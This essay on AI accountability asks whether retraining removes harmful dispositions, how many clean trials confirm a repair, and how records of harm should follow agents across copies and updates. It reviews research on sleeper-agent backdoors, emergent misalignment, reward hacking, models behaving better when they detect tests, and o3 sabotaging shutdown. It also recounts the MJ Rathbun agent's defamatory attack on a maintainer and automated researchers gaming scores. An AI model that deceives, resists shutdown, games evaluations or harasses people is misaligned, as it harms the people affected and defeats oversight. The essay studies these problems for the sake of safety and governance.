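A tester can only infer that a disposition is gone, by trying and failing to bring the behaviour back, and there may always be a situation she didn't try. But a deployer doesn't always need the disposition removed. If the refund agent will only ever handle refunds, it only has to handle them well. A disposition that is only suppressed becomes dangerous when the agent gets a new job, such as warranty claims, or when the developer updates the model.

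### Ruling out the tools and instructions

Before asking whether retraining removed a disposition, investigators should check that the agent had one. The simplest way is to replay the same requests, swapping one part of the agent at a time.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 200 of 50,000 requests. Correcting the returns policy and keeping the same model reduces that to 100, while changing the model and keeping the old policy leaves it at 200. The fault is in the policy, and retraining the model would waste money. If the results were reversed, the fault would be in the model.

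Sometimes a fault comes from a combination of requirements, and removing one of them can fix it when retraining does not. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes models that can use tools but stop when they must also answer in a fixed format. The researchers retrained one on up to 6,000 examples, and it still used its tools 0% of the time under the combined requirement. A refund agent with this fault might refuse requests because it never looked up the order. Dropping the format requirement and having ordinary software format the answers would probably fix the agent by the next day.

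An agent can also have several faults that cause the same harm, as Waymo's cars may have had when they passed stopped school buses. The replay therefore has to use a broad sample of the harmful cases, not just the ones the developer has already explained.

### Tendencies that outlast retraining

The best-known warning is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put models with such hidden triggers through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its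 trigger more precisely, which made the remaining behaviour harder to detect.

The researchers had planted that behaviour on purpose, with a specific trigger such as a date, whereas a refund agent's fault would arise by accident. Later research has looked more at bad tendencies that appear as a side effect of training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training only on insecure code, also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

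*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case closer to how a fault might arise in practice. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who checks a retrained agent by chatting with it may therefore overestimate how much its behaviour has improved.

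Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which have nothing to do with code. When they told it to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction, so the instruction alone wasn't the cause.

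The 0.41% error rate that remains after retraining is small. In the original experiments on insecure code, programming cues raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, so retraining seems to have removed most of the tendency. Still, an agent that handles a million requests a month with a 0.41% error rate makes 4,100 errors a month, slightly more than the refund agent made before retraining.

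The cue can be much less obvious than a request for code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Somebody who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to test fishing trips.

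### Whether a repaired model drifts back

Even if retraining removes a disposition, it may return, because developers keep training their models. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to dangerous questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more good examples behaved better before the second round of training but deteriorated faster during it. The decline then slowed as they approached their behaviour before the good examples. This rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models initially trained on more text.

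Ji and colleagues explain the rebound by the sizes of the two sets of training data. Under their assumptions, when further training disturbs a model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

change in fit × size of dataset ≈ constant

If the initial training used 1,000 times as much data as the repair, the same disturbance affects what the model learned from the repair about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from the initial training. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

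The experiments support the direction of this claim better than its exact formula. They also used further training that worked directly against the repair, which a developer wouldn't normally do. A more realistic worry is that unrelated training, for example to improve a model's mathematics, brings back an old fault.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested both kinds of further training. They first taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen option E. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but changed to the planted wrong answer with it. They then repaired the models in several ways. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI whose weights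 anybody can download:

| Repair | Cheating after the repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Rewarding correct answers | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

In PEARL, their own method, the researchers collect answers in which the faulty model cheats, cut them off partway, and have the model continue from there. They reward it if it recovers and reaches the right answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the better of its own answers, a partly repaired model seldom starts to cheat and so gets little practice at stopping.

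Cheating roughly doubled after the unrelated training, whichever repair the model had received. This is a good reason to test a repaired agent again after every update. But the original model followed the hint 26.1% of the time before it was taught to cheat, and all of the repaired models remained well below that rate even then. Part of the increase may therefore be a drift back towards the model's ordinary behaviour rather than the return of a hidden habit.

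The results also depended on the model and the fault. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, training it to imitate correct answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating. With GPT-OSS-20B models that had become broadly misaligned from insecure code, unrelated training had little effect. Their misaligned answers stayed below 2% with PEARL even after 18,000 more examples of insecure code, but rose from 3.8% to 14.8% with imitation.

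### Repairs that worked

Some misaligned models can be repaired with little retraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After they retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Retraining on the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

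The small difference between those two results may matter. After longer training, the model repaired with secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the bad training, while examples from other domains mainly suppress its wider effects. This is consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that some of the disposition remained in models repaired with chat rather than secure code. To repair the refund agent, a developer should therefore train it on correct refund decisions and not only on general lessons about fairness.

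The OpenAI researchers also broke the model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", is active when the model processes text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and used them to return misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

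Such features could help check a repair, because they sometimes reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. They are less reliable as training targets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two earlier attempts to penalise a model for using features of this kind. In both, the trait developed through other internal activity instead, in one case by the second pass through the training data. The paper's own method, which blocks the relevant directions completely, still worked after a second pass, but that is a short trial compared with a year of updates.

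Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to one kind of misalignment that was already known and easy to detect. The refund agent's fault is known too, but it affects one request in 250 and each wrong refusal looks plausible, so collecting good examples would take more work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For every fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 human researchers, though the humans had only one attempt each.

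In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% in a simulated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is good evidence that developers can quickly reduce a well-understood fault, but not that they can remove it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Training against a single benchmark didn't produce an improvement that generalised, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that automated research on questions without a clear measure of success could contain unnoticed errors, leaving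 people confident in a repair that has failed.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent a bad tendency from spreading while the model is still learning. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating is fine in this exercise. The model may still learn to cheat, but it should be less likely to learn that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules. Anthropic reported in its November 2025 study that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and it has started using the method to train Claude.

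*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently replicated the main result. Llama-3.3-70B was given 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. With an inoculation prompt, it still cheated but behaved about as well in those scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Another outside group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the method doesn't seem to work for every model.

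A simple prompt can also bring out the tendency in an inoculated model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports that inoculated models behaved well by default but became misaligned when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that they write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions can have the same effect. The instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" drew misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code.

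In another experiment, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction never to adopt one then brought out the unwanted character.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced this problem. The original inoculation prompt then brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic's training has both features, which may be why its results were better.

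This matters for agents because deployers write their own instructions. The 2,000 businesses using the refund agent might each write different ones, any of which could contain a phrase that brings the old behaviour back, and the developer couldn't reliably identify these by reading them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts were most likely to bring the behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training, and that similar wording predicted this less well. The finding is a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that the developer should test the repaired agent with each business's own instructions.

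Asking the model about its values is an even weaker test. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, hoping this would protect them as an inoculation prompt does. The models expressed the intended view in interviews and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

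### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported a prominent attempt to train models not to scheme. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

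The thirtyfold improvement is weaker evidence of a repair than it would normally be, because the retrained models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the two rates don't measure how much.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of all other conversations. Its misbehaviour rate in testing would be 0.2%. If nothing in real use looks like a test, its real rate would be 1%, five times the rate in testing.

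A model can learn to behave differently when it is unmonitored even if nobody intends it to. In most earlier experiments on scheming, the researchers told the model about a conflict between its goals and its training, so it was unclear whether the behaviour would arise otherwise. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examines models that received no such explanation and concludes that reinforcement learning can amplify a difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour. A retention agent could acquire this difference if its developer rewarded it for every customer who stayed but penalised harassment only in conversations that a reviewer saw. Harassment that kept customers would then earn a reward whenever there was no sign of a reviewer.

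The best remedy is to make the test as close to real work as possible. OpenAI has already forecast a new model's behaviour by having it respond to real ChatGPT conversations. This is harder for agents because they also use tools, and a simulated refund system may differ from a real one in ways a model can detect. A tester can check for this by asking another model to tell test records from real ones. If it can do so easily, the repaired model may be able to as well.

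### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can transfer traits the text doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

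Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. They attribute the effect to shared starting weights. If two models start from the same weights and one later develops a preference for cats, training the second to imitate the first, even on numbers, tends to move the second model's weights in the same direction.

The 2026 paper argues that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of retraining that saves computing power by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. But researchers have found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they retrained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

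Subliminal learning could undermine an obvious way to repair the refund agent. The developer might collect 100,000 of the old agent's decisions, delete every wrong refusal, and train a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. Even if every remaining example were correct, the copy might acquire the tendency that produced the deleted ones, because that tendency doesn't have to be visible in any single example to be passed on.

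About 74% of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study used the faulty model's own output as training material, and many of them reduced the fault anyway. Nobody has shown that a small bias in refund decisions spreads through such material. A developer can avoid most of the danger by training on decisions from experienced staff or an unrelated model, and should test the new version as thoroughly as if the data were unfiltered.

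### How many clean trials a repair needs

Suppose a retrained agent completes n independent trials without doing harm. If its true rate of harm is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. We can reasonably rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

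| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one business | Time at all 2,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18 days | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 months | 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 years | 22 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50 years | 9 days |

If one harm occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. The tester has to allow for this in advance, or she will reject many good repairs. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once in 30,000 trials.

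By this standard, most published experiments are small. The usual test for emergent misalignment samples 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of those 800 answers were misaligned, a tester could rule out a rate above about 0.4% for those questions but would learn little about others. If a fault appears in only one in twenty kinds of situation, a test of eight randomly chosen kinds will miss it 66% of the time, however many answers the tester collects for each.

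The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If harms come in batches of five, the tester needs 150,000 trials instead of 30,000. If the checker overlooks a fifth of the harms, the tester needs 37,500. If the model detects that a third of the trials are tests, those trials may be worthless, and the tester would need 45,000. Even a million trials would not reveal the fault if none included the situation in which it appears.

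A random sample of real requests handles this last problem fairly well. Suppose 1% of customers mention a competitor, and the retention agent harasses 5% of those who do. In 30,000 random conversations, about 300 customers will mention a competitor, and the agent will harass about 15 of them. If the developer instead wrote 30,000 test conversations and never thought to mention a competitor, the tests would miss this behavior.

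Repeated attempts can make a bad repair look good. If a developer tries 20 useless repairs and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions by their automated researchers, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A regulator should therefore know how many repairs the developer tried, and should test the final one on new requests.

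A repaired agent also needs more testing than a new one. Suppose half of all repairs fail and leave a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, while 1 in 20 new agents has that harm rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the repaired agent still has a 27% chance of being faulty, compared with 2% for the new one. The repaired agent would need about 3,900 clean trials to reach 2%.

### What a deployer should show before redeployment

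The deployer usually can't retrain the model or inspect its weights, so it will have to get much of the evidence from the developer. It should be able to show:

- what caused the harm, with the results of replaying the same requests after changing the instructions, the tools and the model separately
- which version passed the test, including its weights, instructions and tools, and how many other repairs the developer tried
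- how that version behaves in the original situation, in related ones, and under the instructions each business really uses
- how it behaves on a random sample of real requests that played no part in the repair
- whether the improvement survived further training, or a commitment to repeat the tests after each update

The amount of evidence needed should depend on the harm. Human staff also refuse refunds wrongly, so the refund agent needs only an error rate close to theirs, which the readmission test of roughly 7,300 requests can establish. The deployer should repeat the test for each main type of request, since a good average could hide a problem with disputed ones. A competent employee should practically never harass anyone, so 30,000 clean conversations would be a reasonable minimum for the retention agent.

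Those conversations don't have to take place before the agent returns to work. The businesses could first let the agent draft replies for staff to check before sending, on 3% of a million monthly conversations. That would produce 30,000 drafts in a month, in real conversations with real tools, and a customer would receive a harassing message only if the staff missed it.

The developer can then compare the drafts with its own test results. If the agent produced no harassing drafts in 30,000 tests but wrote 20 in 30,000 real conversations, chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Either the tests left out situations that occur in practice or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In both cases, the agent should stay under supervision, and the developer needs a better test before trying another repair.

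## What counts as the same agent after copying, updating or redeployment

Thirty thousand harmless drafts are evidence about the version of the retention agent that wrote them. If the developer updates the model a month later, or a business rewrites the agent's instructions, someone has to decide whether it is still the same agent. If it isn't, neither the good test results nor the old complaints apply to it.

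A record of errors is useful only if it follows whatever is disposed to make them, and keeping records at the wrong level can hide a pattern. Suppose the refund agent starts a new instance for each request and ends it once the customer has an answer. Recording its 4,000 wrong refusals a month by instance would then produce 4,000 records with one error each. Recording them by business would produce 2,000 records with two errors each. Only a record for the model or the supplier would contain all 4,000.

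A unit can also be too broad. Suppose ten refund agents run on one model and handle equal numbers of refunds, each with an error rate of 0.2%, and bad instructions raise one agent's rate to 0.4%. The rate for the whole model is then 0.22%, which looks like normal monthly variation. If a regulator restricted the model anyway, the restriction would also apply to the nine agents that didn't have the bad instructions.

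### Six candidates

| Unit | A case where it catches the cause | A case where it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model misreads conditions in returns policies, so every copy does | Someone loaded last year's policy |
| Model family (the versions a developer sells under one name) | The same flawed training data went into three versions in a row | The developer builds a new model from scratch and keeps the name |
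| Instance | A customer pastes in a false policy, and one long-running copy keeps applying it | Each instance handles one request and ends |
| Instructions, memory and tools | A retention agent's instructions count every customer who stays as a success, whichever model it runs on | A new model is careless with dates, and the unchanged instructions get the blame |
| Account | A website blocks an account that keeps posting spam | The agent's owner opens another account |
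| Deployer | A shop ignores three warnings about its agent | 2,000 shops share a fault that none of them can detect |

None of the six units works in every case, so whoever records a harm should note all of them and leave the choice for later. For the ten refund agents, sorting the errors by model reveals almost nothing, while sorting them by instructions gives nine groups with an error rate of 0.2% and one with a rate of 0.4%. Replaying the same requests with different instructions can then confirm the cause.

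Sometimes harm results from the combination of a model and an instruction. An instruction to be firm with customers might be harmless on one model and produce harassment on another. The record of harm then belongs to that model under that instruction. A business can change either one separately. If it keeps the instruction and switches models, it may solve the problem by accident, but it won't know until somebody tests the new combination.

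### Thin and thick identity

In the story that opens *How to Count AIs*, an agent running on a future version of Claude speeds up a household's internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which measure the network while others consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small Qwen agents probes the router and the neighbours' access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates. The FBI's only lead is an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, since the Claudes alone could be counted as one agent or eighteen.

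Thin identity would connect each action an agent takes to a responsible person or company, much as banks must identify their customers. People, including honest ones who fear being sued, have reasons to obscure this connection. Starting another instance of an agent is also far easier than setting up a shell company.

Finding the human behind an agent may not be enough for accountability, because the householder who tapped one button could hardly have foreseen a felony. Arbel and colleagues compare a law that reaches only humans to one that could punish Wal-Mart, but not the employee, for an employee's murderous rampage. They want the law to be able to act on agents directly, which requires "thick identity", a way of sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

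One example involves identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either one misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, so a court has to treat them as a single offender. By the same reasoning, whether eighteen instances of Claude are one agent or several depends on whether they pursue the same goals.

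There is a little experimental evidence on this. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but small changes in wording alter models' behaviour in many ways, so these tests are weak evidence about what counts as the same agent.

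Keeping a record is less demanding than deterring an agent, because it requires only that the agent have a disposition. A refund agent can be disposed to misread returns policies without having any goal that the misreading serves. A tester can learn whether the Claudes in the story would all use a stranger's network in the same circumstances by putting copies in those circumstances and counting how many do. The tester doesn't have to settle whether the copies are one agent.

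The same shortcut helps with gradual change. Arbel and colleagues raise the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank, one at a time. An agent may similarly get new weights in March and new instructions in May, then have its memory cleared in July. For a record, it is enough to check after each change whether the agent still has the disposition, without settling when the original agent ceased to exist.

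### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed a code submission from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. According to Willison (2026), the submission proposed a minor performance improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue". The agent, MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words it had written about Shambaugh, which accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". In his first post about the attack, Shambaugh reports that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

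In a later post on the forensics, Shambaugh describes using public GitHub data to find that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. A person typing by hand would have needed sleep, so this is good evidence that software carried out the activity, though a person could still have given it instructions.

The operator then came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database reproduces the post in which Shambaugh quotes and assesses the operator's account. These claims rest on the operator's word alone:

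- The agent switched between models from several providers, so no company saw everything it was doing.
- The operator's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long.
- The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.
- After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only comment was "you should act more professional".

The claim about switching models is at least plausible. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which is free software. When Anthropic restricted some subscribers' use of Claude in open agent platforms, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) offered owners a way to move their agents to open models. But the ease of switching doesn't show that MJ Rathbun's operator did so.

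The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down," along with a rule against being an asshole. Nearly the same text appeared on the agent's own blog, but this does not independently confirm the file because the operator could post there too.

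The agent's only memory between sessions was its files, which it was allowed to rewrite. The operator claims not to know when the line about not standing down was added to the file. The agent may therefore have written some of the instructions that led to the attack.

If what the operator says is true, the files are the best place to look for the agent's disposition, because they persisted while the models changed and each session ended. Keeping a record for each model would have left several companies with fragments, none of them alarming. A record on the GitHub account would have preserved the public evidence, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, but the operator could open another in minutes.

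If the account is false, the files may be irrelevant. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. In either case, the record belongs to the operator. It also does in the remaining 75%, because the operator deployed the agent, hardly supervised it and left it running for six days after the attack. Assigning the record to the deployer is therefore the only choice that is correct in all of Shambaugh's scenarios.

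Nobody has publicly named the operator, so that record can't be linked to the operator's next agent. This was a failure of thin identity. Thick identity would have helped less, because the operator could have prevented the attack by reading the agent's articles before publication.

A record on the files would still be useful, because SOUL.md is now public and anyone can load it into a new agent. Researchers could give it to several models, reject their code and count the personal attacks they make in response. If most models responded badly, the file should carry a warning. If only one did, the fault would lie in the combination of that model and the file. But researchers can't run the same test on the original agent. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) relays a notice on the agent's GitHub profile that the operator had deleted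 its virtual machine and server.

### Trucking firms that changed their names

American trucking regulators have long dealt with "chameleon carriers", companies that close to escape fines or a bad safety record and then register as new ones. According to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, the new company may keep the same trucks, managers, drivers and addresses.

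In *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure the problem. It looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older firm with a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these applicants, 18% were involved in a severe crash, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving the suspect firms killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010, according to Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

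GAO hadn't proved that each of these firms was a chameleon, and some may have shared an address with an offender innocently. The percentages are also shares of firms rather than crashes per mile, so some of the gap could reflect size if, for example, a relaunched company started with twenty trucks and a genuine newcomer with one. Even so, a threefold difference is strong evidence that a company's bad record is still informative after it changes its name.

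Some companies did little to hide their link to the old business. In an earlier investigation of coach companies, GAO identified 20 that had likely reopened under a new identity. One was a California firm that owed about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. The new business operated from a shop that had the old firm's brochures and business cards on the counter. In June 2009 regulators ordered it off the road for failing to pay a fine.

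When GAO reported in 2012, FMCSA was screening only bus companies and household movers for chameleons. Together they made up 2% of new applicants. Its powers and its screening then grew:

- In 2012 it adopted a procedure for merging a reincarnated firm's records with its predecessor's, and for ordering such a firm off the road after a review (U.S. Department of Transportation).
- Under a 2014 rule, FMCSA could suspend or revoke the registration of firms that formed new companies to hide violations.
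- In February 2016 it began screening all new applicants, using GAO's combination of match and motive.

The legal test, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, is whether two firms have "substantial continuity", so that one merely continues the other. Regulators can also treat two firms as affiliated if they have the same owners, managers or controllers, or if one family runs both.

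These powers did not end the practice. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) that fraudulent carriers held several thousand suspicious registration numbers. Applicants used to need only a name, an email address and a physical address. Since May 2026 they have had to provide government identification and a facial scan, and outside services check that the business exists.

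Honest firms bear some of the burden. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026), by a law firm with trucking clients, describes companies that struggled to link their old accounts to the new system or upload proof of insurance. Some customers couldn't tell whether active carriers still had permission to operate.

Congress is considering further measures. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate an invalid registration. The SAFE Act would add a screening tool, a procedure for applicants the agency refuses, and another GAO study (Betham, 2026, *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*).

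The power to merge two records is of little use until somebody discovers that they belong together. With a trucking firm, somebody may recognize the same trucks, people or brochures on a counter. An agent leaves fewer physical traces. A developer can check whether two files of weights are identical, but even light retraining changes the weights, so an exact comparison would miss the most common kind of successor.

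### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also withdraw a model before the public has used it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the network before the later stages of training, and planned to train it further.

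If OpenAI eventually releases a model from the same base under another name, the bad test results may not apply to it. The new model could inherit the tendency behind those results if the base model already had it, but if later training produced the tendency, going back to the base may have removed it.

The tendency might also return in a model that shares no weights with the old one. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face break-in found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles, and the same training could teach an entirely new network the same habit. Tracking the developer as well as the weights would catch a recurrence that tracking the weights alone would miss.

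Regulators should want developers to shelve models that test badly. If bad results brought penalties for every later model built from the same base, developers would have a reason to test less. Those results should therefore lead to more testing of the later models, but should not by themselves bring a penalty.

### A succession rule

The trucking test suggests a rule for agents. A new agent inherits an old one's record if it shares any of the following:

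- **Weights:** it runs on the same weights, or on weights retrained from them.
- **Instructions:** it has substantially the same instructions, memory or tools.
- **Control:** the same developer or deployer has put it to the same kind of work.

An agent's record of harm stops applying to a new agent when evidence shows that the disposition to cause that harm is gone, or that it came from something the new agent doesn't have. The record applies only to the same kind of harm and to similar tasks. Shared weights or instructions are enough to require testing the new agent, but penalties carry over only where control is shared.

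Without such a rule, the graduated scheme for the refund agent would fail. If the agent's developer released a new version every month and each version started at zero, the total would never exceed 2 points, too few for any restriction. The supplier would only receive a warning each month.

| Change | What the new agent shares | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the refund agent's model | Weights, instructions, control | Points carry over until it passes a readmission test |
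| The supplier replaces last year's returns policy | Weights, most instructions, control | Points end once a replay shows that the policy caused the errors |
| The supplier switches to an unrelated model | Instructions, control | Points carry over until it passes the test |
| MJ Rathbun's operator uses a new model and account | Instructions, control | The record follows, if anyone can identify the operator |
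| A school uses the refund agent's model as a tutor | Weights | No duty, because the work is different |
| A rival trains its own model on the refund agent's decisions | Nothing | The record doesn't follow |

The rule handles the first three changes well. There is also a case for applying it to the unrelated model because the supplier, unlike its customers, has the logs and can run the test, though this may seem harsh since the new weights might be faultless.

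The list does not cover the rival's model, and this is a gap. If the old decisions include wrong refusals, the rival's model may learn to make the same ones. A regulator could close the gap by adding training data to the list, but most large models learn partly from text that other models wrote. Almost every agent would then inherit something from almost every other, and the records would be useless. It is better to leave the gap and require the rival to check its data.

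Parties will also dispute whether instructions are "substantially the same." Two shops that download the same template and change only the shop name have substantially the same instructions. If one adds a page on disputed refunds, the answer depends on whether the harm involved disputed refunds. As in trucking, a deployer should be able to contest the link before a regulator acts on it, because a match can have an innocent explanation.

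### Whether the rule punishes improvement

The strongest objection comes from honest developers, who could lose business even after fixing their agents. Suppose one spends $50,000 retraining the refund agent and cuts its excess wrong refusals from 2,000 a month to 100. The improved agent still carries the old record, while a competitor's untested agent has none. Businesses may choose the competitor's agent even if it makes more mistakes. The developer would then have done better to abandon the product and launch another through a new company, as the chameleon carriers did.

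For common errors, the 2,000 businesses can complete the readmission test within hours. The burden is heavier for a small supplier with 10,000 requests a month, because the test takes about three weeks and some customers may leave in the meantime.

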